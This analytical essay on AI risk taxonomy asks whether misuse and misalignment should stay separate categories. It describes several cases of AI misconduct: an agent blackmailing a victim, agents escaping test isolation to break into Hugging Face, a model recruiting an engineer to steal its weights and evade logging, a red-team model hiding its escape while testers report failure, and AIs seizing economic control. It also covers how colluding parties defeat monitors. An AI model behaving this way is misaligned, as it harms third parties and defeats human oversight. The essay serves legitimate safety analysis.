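# Should misuse and misalignment remain separate categories of AI risk, or give way to continuous dimensions?

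## What misuse and misalignment mean, and what makes a case mixed

People who study AI risks usually sort them by who or what is at fault. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a criminal has a chatbot write malicious software. Misalignment means that an AI system acts against what its makers wanted, as when a coding assistant fakes the results of its own tests. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024) notes that speakers at one 2024 meeting disagreed about whether AI risk comes in three types or four, but all of them included these two. These categories are harder to apply to AI agents, which are systems that work toward a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser or an email account. A person can give an agent a harmful job, and the agent can then add harmful decisions of its own.

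Suppose a thief buys stolen logins for bank and email accounts, gives them to an agent running on a commercial model, and tells it to raise 20,000 dollars by Friday. The thief expects the agent to empty the accounts, but the bank blocks the transfers. The agent then searches one victim's mailbox, finds letters about her brother's psychiatric treatment, and writes to the brother demanding money for its silence. The thief did not know the brother existed and would have forbidden the blackmail because it was too likely to attract the police. The company that built the model wanted neither the theft nor the blackmail.

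This case could count as misuse, because the thief wanted to harm somebody and nothing would have happened without the thief. But it could also count as misalignment, since no person ordered the step that harmed the brother.

### Google DeepMind's definitions

Google DeepMind's researchers have published definitions exact enough to try on this case. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four areas of risk, drawn so that similar defences suit the risks within each:

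- Misuse: a user intentionally uses the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: a short run of outputs causes harm that the developer did not intend, and the system did not know that it would.
- Structural risks: harm comes out of the dealings of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented it.

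Because it is unclear what "knowingly" means for software, Shah and colleagues give a test. Behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must lie in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words. It counts if researchers could train a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) to detect it. Intrinsic reasons include bad inputs to training, such as a reward for the wrong thing, and flaws in what the model came to believe or pursue.

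On this test, misalignment covers more than the scheming machine people usually picture. A lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned. So is a trading model whose training rewarded profit and punished insider dealing only when someone caught it, even if the model ended up "honestly" treating its trades as legitimate. Shah and colleagues contrast these with a system that tells a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. Nobody had told the system about the funeral, so the reason for the harm lies outside the system, and the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment.

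The agent in the invented case had access to the letters and used them because they were embarrassing. The attempted theft is misuse, and the blackmail is misalignment if the agent's training had taught it to reach a target by whatever means worked. Real cases are harder to classify because outsiders rarely know why an agent acted as it did. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that looks for deceptive AI behaviour in public reports, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files it was not asked to delete. The study allows that the agent may have been pursuing another aim, or may have misread or forgotten its instructions. It has its classifier assume ordinary error when in doubt.

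Both main definitions depend on the developer's intent, which has odd results. What the thief thinks of the blackmail doesn't affect whether the agent was misaligned. (How far an agent departs from the wishes of the people directing it is a separate quantity, *divergence*.) And if a company builds a model to commit fraud, and the model commits fraud for a paying customer, the case is strictly neither misuse nor misalignment, because nobody has gone against the developer's intent.

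Other sources use different people's intentions, values or rules as the standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts a system as misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, refer to outcomes that conflict with human values "irrespective of developer intentions". Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) argue in *Deviant Machines* that an analyst should name whose rule the agent broke: the user's, the developer's, or that of a third party whose systems it touched. For misuse, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, compares each use with the purpose the provider intended and records whether a deployer, a user or a third party misused the system. The choice of standard can change whether a system counts as misaligned.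 For example, if an agent robs people on a thief's instructions, it is aligned with the thief's intentions but misaligned with those of nearly everyone else.

"Intention" is also ambiguous. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that it can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the person would have endorsed. Unless analysts choose one of these meanings before they look at the outcome, they can call almost any bad result unintended.

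### Four cells

Whether a case is misuse depends on what the user wanted, and whether it is misalignment depends on why the AI did what it did. Shah and colleagues note that one can assess misalignment on a given input by examining the model alone, but judging misuse requires looking at the wider setting. Because the user's intent does not determine the AI's reasons, a case can be misuse, misalignment, both, or neither.

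| | No intrinsic reason that the developer would reject | An intrinsic reason that the developer would reject |
|---|---|---|
| **A user intends harm** | Misuse only: a hacker attacks critical infrastructure with the help of an AI that takes each step for routine maintenance | Both: a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its own weights, the files that make up the model |
| **No user intends harm** | Neither: an AI running a power grid overloads a line that, unknown to it, needed repair | Misalignment only: an AI gives its overseers confident answers that it knows to be wrong |

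The examples come from Shah and colleagues, except that their hacker does not disguise the request. The disguise matters because a model that recognises a cyberattack and helps anyway also causes harm knowingly and against the developer's intent, so on a literal reading the case belongs in the cell marked "both". This is true even if the model helps because of a weak safeguard and not a motive of its own. The test of intrinsic reasons covers flaws in training as well as motives, and a weak habit of refusal is a flaw in training. Read literally, the definitions make pure misuse a smaller class than ordinary talk of misuse suggests.

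A recent example of misalignment without misuse occurred in July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Lemieux and Abouzeid report that about 700 agents took part and that no human directed the attack, although people had built the environment, granted the access and set the tasks. At least one agent acted "knowingly" even in a strict, everyday sense. Großmann quotes its remark that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", after which it argued for continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

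The cell for neither label holds structural risks as well as mistakes. A case that lands there can still do great damage.

### Three kinds of mixed case

A case is mixed when a person's choices and the AI's own decisions or departures from intended behavior both matter, so neither "misuse" nor "misalignment" alone describes it.

Sometimes one party's act enables the other's. When an AI recruits a human to steal its weights, the AI acts first, and the human's malice allows the theft to succeed. Misuse can also come first. Grey and Segerie observe that it can lead to misalignment by corrupting a model's training. A saboteur who adds bad examples to the training data may have left long before the model first does harm. Because the two acts are separate, an investigator can label each one, and stopping either may prevent the harm.

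In other cases, misuse and misalignment contribute at the same time and can't be separated into successive stages. The thief supplied the criminal purpose and the stolen logins, while the agent chose the victim and the method.

Sometimes it is unclear who decided to cause the harm. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an article defaming Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Matplotlib software project, after its code was rejected. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the person running the agent came forward anonymously, called the affair a "social experiment", and said he neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harm from AI, lists the deployer as unknown. If the operator's account is true, the agent chose to attack Shambaugh. If it is false,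 a person may have used the agent to harass him. Better records could settle a case like this, which may not be mixed at all, but they would not settle the thief's case, where all the facts are already known.

### Ways of sorting, and what the argument is about

Researchers were sorting AI dangers by cause before today's agents existed. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classified them by four causes (a deliberate act, a mistake, the environment, and the system's own changes to itself) and by whether they arose before or after deployment. Yampolskiy thought an AI deliberately made malevolent was the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against. He conceded that most problems could fit several categories, and placed each where it was most likely to occur. By 2019 the usual division was between misuse and accident. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot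 and Dafoe (2019) objected that both terms draw attention to the last step before the harm. In the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, for example, the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers under pressure to impress a new chief executive had switched off the emergency brake. They also cited the European railway system before the First World War. On one much-debated account, its interlocking timetables hurried governments into mobilising, although the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a structural perspective, for situations in which the risk would stay about the same even if one person behaved better. Dafoe also co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper, which replaces accident with misalignment and mistakes.

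There are now three competing schemes for classifying cases. Under *exclusive categories*, every case gets exactly one label. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of scheme for risks collected from 74 earlier documents. It labels the cause of each risk as human, AI or "Other", which covers both risks that arise between the two and risks whose cause is unclear. This makes counting simple, but it would put the thief's agent under "Other" along with risks whose descriptions leave open whether a human or an AI causes them.

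With *overlapping labels*, a case can have both labels, one or neither. Shah and colleagues take this position, describing their areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise accept that misuse and misalignment interact, but deny that this is a reason to collapse them into one "universal risk equation".

With *graded dimensions*, an analyst scores each case on several scales, such as human intent, specificity of instruction and AI autonomy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies dimensions to the most extreme risks, and Lemieux and Abouzeid grade an agent's autonomy instead of assuming it. The thief's case would score high on intent to steal, low on specificity and high on autonomy. An analyst can also record labels and scores side by side.

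Critics of the two categories often fail to separate three claims: that mixed cases are common, that the categories are unstable (careful people with the same facts would label a case differently), and that something else would work better. Ngo's short talk touches on all three. Ngo argues that once AIs are agents, misusing one means telling it to do something autonomously, which looks much like misalignment except at the very start. Ngo concludes that the distinction is of little use to engineers or governments, and that they should think about a *misaligned coalition*, a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, whoever leads it.

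Mixed cases could be common without making the categories unstable. Many crimes involve both burglary and assault, and courts still distinguish the two. Grey and Segerie say that most real risks combine several causes, but keep the categories because they help with explanation. Categories can also be unstable where no case is mixed. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter places negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. That case isn't mixed, because the uncertainty is only about the people involved.

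Even if the categories are unstable, a replacement won't necessarily do better. Two analysts who disagree over whether a case is misuse may disagree just as much over how high to score human intent. "Illegitimate" is at least as contestable as "misuse", and Ngo admits to having no clear classification of the types of coalition. Counting incidents can show whether mixed cases are common, but showing that the categories are unstable would require several people to label the same files independently. Showing that another scheme works better would require trying both on the same task, such as choosing safeguards for a new model.

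## The case for keeping the two categories

Defenders of the two categories can argue that they help developers choose safeguards. Shah and colleagues drew their areas of risk for that purpose, sorting them by "which actor, if any, has bad intent". That actor is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. The other two areas are mistakes and structural risks. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to prevent most severe harm from mistakes, while structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't supply alone. A criminal and a rogue model could carry out the same cyberattack, but a developer would have to stop them in different ways. Sorting risks by subject, with cyberattacks in one group and loss of human control in another, would put both attacks in the same group despite that difference.

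### Categories that follow defences

A developer addresses misuse by trying to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. Shah and colleagues propose that the developer first test whether a model could contribute to severe harm. If it could, the developer would train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for users who try to get around the refusals, limit risky abilities to vetted customers, and protect the weights from theft.

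The developer guards against misalignment first by trying to give the model the right aims. People can't always tell whether a very capable system's answer is good, so Shah and colleagues propose having AI systems help them, for instance by having two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers. The developer then looks for situations in which the model behaves badly and trains it on those. In case this fails, the developer also treats the model like an untrusted employee, limiting what it can access and logging what it does.

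Misuse and misalignment call for different safeguards. Developers can retrain a misaligned model but not a criminal who misuses one, and vetting customers does not stop a model from deceiving its overseers. Monitoring and access control are used against both risks, and Ngo thinks that much of the technical work overlaps, but these measures serve a different purpose in each case. For example, developers use access control to prevent misuse by restricting who can use the model, whereas guarding against misalignment involves restricting the resources available to the model itself.

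One commenter under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* made the same argument with guns. Better safety protocols may stop an actor from firing a real gun he thinks is a prop, while school shootings call for laws and security. David Krueger, who wrote the post, replied that AI is very unlike guns, and the commenter agreed, especially about AIs that pursue goals. Guns don't choose their targets, so the comparison supports separate defences only where one party makes all the decisions.

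Shah and colleagues don't rely on such clean cases, since they say their scheme is "not a categorization". The areas work more like headings on a checklist, and a scenario that falls under two gets the precautions from both. Overlap between cases is therefore a problem for the scheme only if the combined precautions don't work.

Their example of the AI that recruits a person to smuggle out its weights is only one sentence long, so it helps to fill in the steps. Suppose a model working inside its developer's company is trying to copy itself to an outside server. It can't reach the files that hold its weights, but it can message staff, and it finds an engineer who has access and a grudge against the company. The model offers the engineer a share of whatever the copy earns, and explains which files to take and when nobody will be checking the logs. The engineer copies the files.

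The theft needed both a willing model and an engineer with access, so any one defence from either list would have stopped it if it had worked. Better training might have removed the model's motive, and a monitor might have caught the message to the engineer. On the misuse side, Shah and colleagues recommend limiting the number of people who can access the weights on their own, and giving staff software that lets them work on a model without handling its files.

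This reasoning depends on *additivity*, the assumption that a developer can handle a mixed case by applying the defences for misuse and those for misalignment together. Shah and colleagues tentatively expect this to work. They think it will be productive to "primarily include mitigations from each of the component areas", but concede that future work should consider defences made for combinations of risks.

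The concession is needed because additivity requires each defence to keep working when the other party is also hostile. Many defences against a malicious person rely on a trustworthy AI to refuse the request or watch the conversation, and many defences against a misaligned AI rely on trustworthy people to read flagged outputs and decide what to do. In the weights theft, the engineer might receive the alert about the model's messages, and the model might summarise the access logs. Even if the developer had installed every defence on both lists, the two culprits would then be in charge of them.

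Shah and colleagues describe this danger between two AIs, warning that an AI monitor may itself be misaligned and choose not to report what it sees. A recruited employee creates the same problem, with a human in place of one of the AIs. A defence designed for the combination might send alerts to a reviewer who is outside the team that works with the model and whom the model cannot contact. That rule is unnecessary on either list when only one party is hostile.

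Additivity can also fail when a defence against one danger makes the other worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Developers commonly use human ratings to train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make the model more useful to someone who wants to misuse it, and only the training for harmlessness counters this. Clever prompts can get around that training, and a small amount of further training can undo it. The paper also cites the developers of constitutional AI, a method in which a model instead of a person supplies the training feedback, who acknowledged that their work makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

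The severity of the trade-off depends partly on whose wishes the model follows. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system aligned, as a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, only the developer's intent counts, so a model that fully respected a law-abiding developer's intent would turn the criminal away. This would protect the public from the developer's customers, but not from a malicious developer or a thief who steals the weights and retrains the model to obey.

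Although this trade-off weakens additivity, it is a good reason not to merge misuse and misalignment. An engineer with only one category for both can't record that a new training method lowered one risk and raised the other. This is an argument against Ngo's proposal to stop asking whether humans or AIs lead a coalition, but a much weaker one against graded dimensions, since an analyst who scores human intent and divergence separately can also see the trade-off.

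### Blurred boundaries

Critics often point to cases that seem to lie between the two categories, but defenders can reply that nearly every useful word has unclear cases. Day and night are different, for example, even though nobody can name the minute when one becomes the other.

Some philosophers would reject this reply. In *Traditional literary interpretation versus subversive interpretation*, Edward recounts a dispute on the point between Jacques Derrida and John Searle. Derrida held that a distinction has to be "rigorous and precise" to count as one, at least in theoretical work. Searle answered that a category can be legitimate even if some cases are inherently indeterminate, and that this view was hardly eccentric given how much philosophers had written about vagueness. Edward sides with Searle, and the literature on vagueness gives good reason to, since Derrida's standard would rule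 out "tall", "child" and "heap" as well as "misuse".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes two kinds of borderline case. A case is *relative* if one way of investigating can't settle it but another might, and *absolute* if no investigation could, because the meaning of the word doesn't determine an answer. The MJ Rathbun affair, in which nobody knows whether a person ordered an agent's attack on a programmer, looks relative. Better records might settle it, so the difficulty lies in the evidence rather than the categories.

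Absolute borderline cases give rise to the *sorites paradox*. A one-day-old human is a child, and one more day never turns a child into an adult, so it seems to follow that a hundred-year-old is a child. That conclusion is absurd, but the paradox doesn't show that there is no difference between children and adults.

The case of the thief's agent can be arranged in a similar series. In the first version, the thief dictates the blackmail letter word for word. In the second, the thief tells the agent to blackmail someone whose emails are in the mailbox, and in the third, to use whatever it finds there. In the fourth, the thief asks only for the money, by any means, and in the fifth, the thief forbids blackmail. The blackmail is the thief's decision in the first version and the agent's in the last, but no single change of wording shifts it from one to the other. The reply from vagueness works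 well here because the two ends are plainly different, even though the middle is unclear.

Vagueness does not explain every mixed case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* explains that a sorites series needs values ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies. The theft of the weights isn't in the middle of any such series, because the engineer clearly meant harm and the model clearly acted against its developer. It belongs to both categories, just as a red car is both a red thing and a car. This is a problem only if the categories are exclusive, and the remedy is to allow both labels, since the problem would remain even if every definition were perfectly sharp.

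Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, describes another sort of unclarity that comes closer to what makes mixed cases hard. To apply "tall", we only have to decide how much height is enough, but to apply "intelligent", we also have to decide which abilities count and how to weigh them. Similarly, giving the thief's case a single label requires weighing the thief's criminal purpose against the agent's choice of victim and method. Two analysts could agree on every fact and on how far each factor was present, but still choose different labels because they weigh the factors differently.

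Vague words can still be informative. According to Égré, hearing that someone is tall makes greater heights more probable without strictly ruling any out. Similarly, a safety team that hears "misuse" will think a malicious user more likely and look at the account first. The label helps even if the case later turns out to be mixed.

How much continuous dimensions would help depends on how many cases lie near the boundary between misuse and misalignment. Psychiatrists have long debated the same question about mental disorders. In *Distinguishing between the validity and utility of psychiatric diagnoses*, Kendell and Jablensky (2003) found little evidence that "zones of rarity", meaning gaps in which few patients fall, separate most recognised disorders. *Clusters, lines and webs* describes how ICD-11, the latest edition of the World Health Organization's disease manual, later dropped the traditional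 subtypes of schizophrenia. Clinicians now rate six groups of symptoms, such as depressive and manic ones, on a four-point scale of severity. The manual kept the wider category of psychotic disorders and uses these ratings within it.

The appeal to vagueness succeeds when few cases lie near the line and a dispute over one of them does little harm. If most cases lie there, the labels still have a meaning, but people applying them will often be guessing. Even then, the labels might be useful, and Kendell and Jablensky treat validity and usefulness as separate matters. The editors of ICD-11 dropped the subtypes because they found too little evidence that these predicted patients' outcomes or which treatment would help. The equivalent test for misuse and misalignment is whether the label helps a developer pick the right defence, which leads back to Shah and colleagues' argument. If that argument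 fails, the appeal to vagueness wouldn't be enough to justify keeping the categories.

### A common misreading

The categories also help explain AI risk to newcomers. Krueger's post attacked an older version of the division, between "accident" and "misuse", as misleading. In a reply, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked what words Krueger would use instead for two stories about AGI (artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do nearly any intellectual work). In both stories an AGI kills every human, but only in one did the people who turned it on want that.

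Byrnes finds that newcomers assume he means murderous people using AI as a tool. That danger is familiar, whereas a machine that kills against its makers' wishes sounds like science fiction. He complains that some still think he means misuse "even after the first 25 times" he has told them otherwise. Another commenter had met the same misconception and wanted a pair of terms to correct it.

If people mistakenly believe that AI is dangerous only when bad people use it, they will think it is enough to keep AI away from bad people, and that a well-meaning company has little to fear from its own models. They will see no reason to fund alignment research or to ask a respectable laboratory how it tests its systems.

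The evidence for Byrnes's claim is thin, only two people's impressions of their own conversations in or before January 2023. Anyone explaining the subject today can also cite a real example that Byrnes didn't have then of AI doing harm that no person had directed, because agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Even if newcomers still make the mistake, a speaker can correct it without a full set of categories, just by making clear whether anybody wanted the harm. Krueger answered that people should spell out what they mean. Byrnes tried this and arrived at "not specifically intended & desired by the people who pressed 'run'", which is accurate but too long to serve as a name. A specialist could get the same information from a score for human intent, but a newcomer would need the scale explained first, so two ordinary words are quicker.

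The term "misalignment" also avoids two problems with "recklessness", because it describes the AI system. One commenter had proposed "recklessness" in place of "accident". Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, objected that researchers who didn't feel reckless would think themselves exempt. He also feared that people would argue about developers' psychology and stop looking at the AI's properties.

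But Byrnes's two stories don't exactly match misuse and misalignment as Shah and colleagues define them. Byrnes goes by what the people who turned the AI on wanted, and in his stories those people also built it. Shah and colleagues go by the developer's intent, so a rented model that knowingly does a criminal's bidding can count as misaligned. A newcomer who hears that case called "misalignment" will again picture the wrong story. Using the two words corrects the misreading only if the speaker also says whose intent they refer to.

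### Bensinger's tie-break

Some people need one label per case, for instance to fill in a database or draw a chart, and allowing both labels doesn't help them. In the same discussion, Bensinger offered a rule for choosing one. If someone builds an AI to make themselves dictator but hasn't worked out how to align it, and the AI does something else entirely, Bensinger classes this as an accident. He argues that the builder's goal is irrelevant if the builder is "completely unable to achieve that goal", and that events will unfold much as they would in any other accident.

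Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give an independent reason for keeping the two categories. Unless an AGI is sufficiently aligned, its operators can't get it to act reliably on their goals, so they can't use it to carry out a plan to set up a dictatorship. If the AI is uncontrollable, a would-be dictator using it poses roughly the same kind of danger as a careless philanthropist would.

One way to make Bensinger's rule exact is to ask whether the harm would have been the same with the philanthropist in the dictator's place. If so, the dictator's intention made no difference, and the case belongs with misalignment. This test assumes that somebody else would have switched the AI on. Perhaps only the dictator was ambitious enough to run an AI that cautious people had left alone. His intention then had no effect on what the AI did, but it is the reason the AI was running. Vetting users, which is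 a defence against misuse, would have prevented the disaster. An analyst who applied the rule and then looked up only the defences for misalignment would overlook vetting. The rule therefore fits poorly with the idea that risks should be categorised by the defences against them.

Cases of partial control are harder to classify. The AI might obey the dictator at first, cutting the army's communications and locking the parliament out of its building, so that the coup succeeds. A month later it might stop taking orders and run the country for its own purposes. Bensinger's rule as stated doesn't apply, because the dictator was not completely unable to achieve the goal. Explaining the outcome takes both the dictator's intention, which led to the coup, and the AI's misalignment, which left no human governing afterwards.

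An analyst could label the two harms separately, with the coup as misuse and the loss of human control as misalignment. That works when one harm follows the other, but not for the thief's agent, because a single blackmail letter resulted from both the thief's criminal purpose and the agent's choice of victim. The analyst could instead ask which party contributed more, but that brings back Égré's problem of how to weigh unlike things.

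Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung help to show when partial control will be common. They argue that alignment comes in degrees, and that a partly aligned system might permit single acts of misuse, which could be catastrophic if the system is powerful enough. They also separate *static* alignment, where an AI's goals match a person's at present, from *dynamic* alignment, where the AI's goals keep up as the person's change. Someone who wants to release a pathogen may need an AI's cooperation for only a few weeks, while a dictator needs it for years, through changes of plan, and static alignment won't last that long. Bensinger's rule should therefore work better for long political schemes, like the one in his example, than for one-off attacks, where a little control is enough.

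Bensinger's rule draws a sharp line through a vague term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging such lines by whether they are simple, respect clear cases of the old usage, and are fruitful. The rule is simple, but it respects old usage less well, since most people would describe an attempt to seize a country with AI as misuse even if the attempt failed. Whether it is fruitful depends on who is using it. Engineers predicting how a disaster will unfold can ignore a person's wish that had no influence on the AI, but people deciding who may have access to the AI would be unwise to ignore that wish.

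### Rare exceptions or ordinary overlaps

Some defenders of the categories could say that mixed cases are rare and that a scheme for sorting risks can tolerate a few cases that don't fit. Others grant that mixed cases are common but hold that the labels should be kept anyway.

No named writer has defended in detail the claim that unclear cases are rare. Byrnes comes closest, in his discussion with Krueger. He admits that it can be unclear whether an AGI is doing what its designers intended, so he calls his distinction "pretty solid" but not "rock solid". He regards the unclear cases as "edge-cases" that one can set aside most of the time. His example of a clear case is an AGI that seeks power and kills everyone, which nobody could mistake for something its designers wanted.

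Byrnes says this in a few sentences of a comment and gives no figures. He was talking about what a future AGI might do to humanity as a whole, so his remark has little bearing on today's fraud and hacking. In his edge cases, the designers' intention is unclear, which is different from a person and an AI both clearly contributing. In the same exchange he agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy. His example was a war in which AGIs fighting for two countries wipe out humanity in the crossfire, which he would call neither an accident nor misuse. He defends the distinction between outcomes that the designers intended and outcomes that they didn't.

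Unlike Byrnes, Shah and colleagues expect many scenarios to mix misuse and misalignment. They keep the two labels because each one points to a set of defences. Bensinger's view doesn't require mixed cases to be rare either, since he has a rule for handling them. A count of incidents that found mixed cases everywhere could refute Byrnes, but it wouldn't refute Shah and colleagues. Their view would be weakened if developers applied both sets of defences to mixed cases and the harm still occurred.

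## The case that mixed cases are normal and the categories fail

Four critics object to the two categories for different reasons, so a good answer to one may not answer the others. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, argues that a disaster need not come from a single party's values. David Manheim argues that no sharp line separates an AI that follows orders from one that acts on its own. Krueger says that people who talk of accidents and misuse forget negligence and competition. Ngo thinks misuse and misalignment look the same once the AI is an agent.

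### Bob's purchase

Grace defines the categories by what each party wanted. A disaster is misuse if the people involved wanted the bad outcome, and misalignment if the AI wanted it and its human creators didn't. It is an accident if nobody in power wanted it and it happened through error.

In her counterexample, a man called Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy. His business will thrive with the AI, and he will struggle without it. Many other companies find such systems profitable, but the systems slowly gather resources and influence, and their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob suspects that if this continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. He probably doesn't hesitate to buy one, just as companies don't hesitate to run petrol vehicles when their managers expect climate change to be a catastrophe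 in the distant future. The AIs eventually make the future worthless by putting all the resources in the universe into a host of flourishing twenty-first-century businesses.

The AIs' values won, which sounds like misalignment. But Bob knowingly chose that outcome over a long human future in which his business did worse, which sounds like misuse. The AI's makers or the legislators may also have left the decision to Bob by mistake, so for them it could be an accident.

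Grace explains the puzzle by noting that the technology created a new option, in which Bob gets a great business and the AI gets the future. Bob and the AI both prefer this to the old arrangement, but the rest of the world is worse off. Bob would have turned the AI down if he had cared more about distant generations, and buying it would have done no such harm if it had wanted what people want. "They chose it together", Grace writes, so it may make no sense to ask whose values the outcome came from.

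Her argument is a serious problem for definitions that assume one culprit. Grey and Segerie, for example, sort risks by who or what "bears primary responsibility", and add that misalignment risks arise despite good human intentions. Bob's intentions were not good, so on this definition his case can't be misalignment, even though the AI's values ruined the future.

If the labels can overlap, an analyst can mark the case as both. Grace nearly does this herself when she writes that the choice needed Bob to be a misuser and the AI to be misaligned. Each label also points to something that would have prevented the disaster. If the AIs had been aligned with their buyers, they would have given their gains to Bob and the other owners. Bob would have bought such an AI even more readily, but the purchase would not have given the future away to a machine. And if law or conscience had stopped people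 from buying the misaligned version, it would never have gained its influence.

The problem with this reply is that Bob may not count as a misuser. Google DeepMind's definition requires a user who intentionally uses the AI to cause harm, and Bob is using it to sell more of his product. He foresees the loss of the future and accepts it, but it is not his goal. The case is also a structural risk under the same definitions, because other buyers would have brought about the same result if Bob had refused, and aligning his AI alone would have changed little. Marking the case as both misuse and misalignment therefore requires a wider meaning of "misuse" that includes harms a person merely foresees. Under that meaning, many people who drive petrol cars are misusing them, because they foresee the harm from their emissions. A scale of human intent avoids the problem, because an analyst can record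 that Bob foresaw and accepted the harm without deciding whether he is a misuser.

Grace says that Bob's story "isn't a weird corner case" but a natural way for an economy to destroy the future. She doesn't count cases, but relies on a familiar mechanism, in which markets often produce deals that suit both sides and harm somebody else. AI adds a product with aims of its own. But the case is mixed only if Bob knows what he is doing, which Grace stipulates with a "let's say". If he had no idea, he would just be the customer of a misaligned product. Her argument gives a good reason to expect mixed cases where the harm is remote and buyers have heard the warnings. It applies less to fraud or hacking, where the criminal wants something from a particular victim.

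### Manheim's four stories

People often try to settle whether AI risk is "really" misuse by asking whether AI is autonomous. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses the reasoning of people who speak publicly about AI risk, found eight speakers who argued that AI systems are tools with no will of their own, and that any danger to civilisation therefore starts with human misuse.

Manheim thinks this question has no clean answer. To show this, he gives four stories set in 2028, about five years after he wrote them.

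In one, a financial firm trains a model to trade after three failed attempts. The firm tells the model to use only the funds it has been given, then lets it trade. The model also has access to much of the firm's internal data, and some of its best strategies turn out to be illegal, such as trading ahead of the firm's own customers. Staff may check the trades now and then, but the model's reasoning is opaque and they aren't really looking for misconduct. The model makes a moderate profit and nobody notices.

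In another, a terrorist group wants to blackmail a government into releasing a prisoner. It tells an AI system to work out a plan, keep it secret, and present it before carrying it out. The system decides to kidnap an official, but isn't sure the plan will work, so it arranges a rehearsal. It forges emails to lure a randomly chosen person, hires a cab company, and tells the people involved that this is a surprise birthday party. The victim ends up locked in a rented room with a disabled phone. The group, which doesn't know about the rehearsal, decides the plan is too risky, shuts the system down and erases the logs, leaving nobody who knows where the victim is.

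In the third story, a red team at an AI laboratory tests a partly trained model for dangerous behaviour by asking it to build an autonomous version of itself. The model hides what it is doing and gets a copy out of the laboratory, while the team reports that the attempt failed. The copy then tries to work out what an autonomous AI would do. Because experts call such systems unwise and most countries ban them, it concludes that it must be malevolent and starts hiding and gathering resources.

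In the last story, the builders hope to create a sentient machine, so they tell a system to be self-aware and choose its own goals. At first it checks in with them and its goals seem harmless. Within months they no longer understand what it is doing, but it pays their company large dividends and they keep quiet. It eventually controls almost all the world's capital through a chain of intermediaries.

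| Story | What people told the system | What it settled for itself | What the people wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading model | Trade, within a budget | Which strategies to use, including illegal ones | Profit, with little curiosity about its source |
| Kidnapping | Plan in secret and report back | Whether to rehearse, and on whom | Blackmail, but not this victim |
| Red team | Build an autonomous version of itself | How to escape, and what autonomy meant | To find out whether it was dangerous |
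| Chosen goals | Choose its own goals | Nearly everything | An independent machine |

Independence increases from the trading model to the system that chooses its goals, but disobedience does not. The most independent system follows its instructions exactly. It is harder to say whether the less independent kidnapping system obeyed, because a rehearsal could be part of making the plan or part of carrying it out. Manheim concludes that autonomy is mostly a distraction in deciding whether a risk counts as misuse.

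Manheim's stories undermine the eight speakers' argument, since an AI can follow orders and still end up in control. They don't show that misuse itself is a matter of degree, however, because an AI's autonomy can vary by degrees without the user's intent doing so. Manheim himself remarks that the kidnapping system would look clever and successful if someone had asked it to arrange a real surprise party. The system would be just as autonomous in that case, and only the purpose would differ. The terrorists could also forge the emails themselves, which would reduce the system's autonomy without changing their purpose. Anyone who defines misuse by what the user wanted can therefore accept everything Manheim says about autonomy.

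The story of the chosen goals is hard to classify for a different reason. No user intended harm, so it isn't misuse. It is misalignment if the developers would reject the system's reasons, but they asked it to find its own. They would presumably have objected to a takeover of the world economy if told of it in advance, but their instruction allowed it, and they raised no objection while the money came in. Großmann's warning about "intention" applies here, because the case is misaligned if the word means an outcome the developers would have endorsed beforehand, and aligned if it means their explicit instruction.

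### Negligence and competition

Krueger criticizes the older pair of terms, "accident" and "misuse". Krueger thinks most of the risk of human extinction from AI is structural, like climate change, and expects companies to release AI systems recklessly, without accounting for the harm to everyone else. In Krueger's view, this happens by default with any technology that can greatly harm third parties, unless regulators step in.

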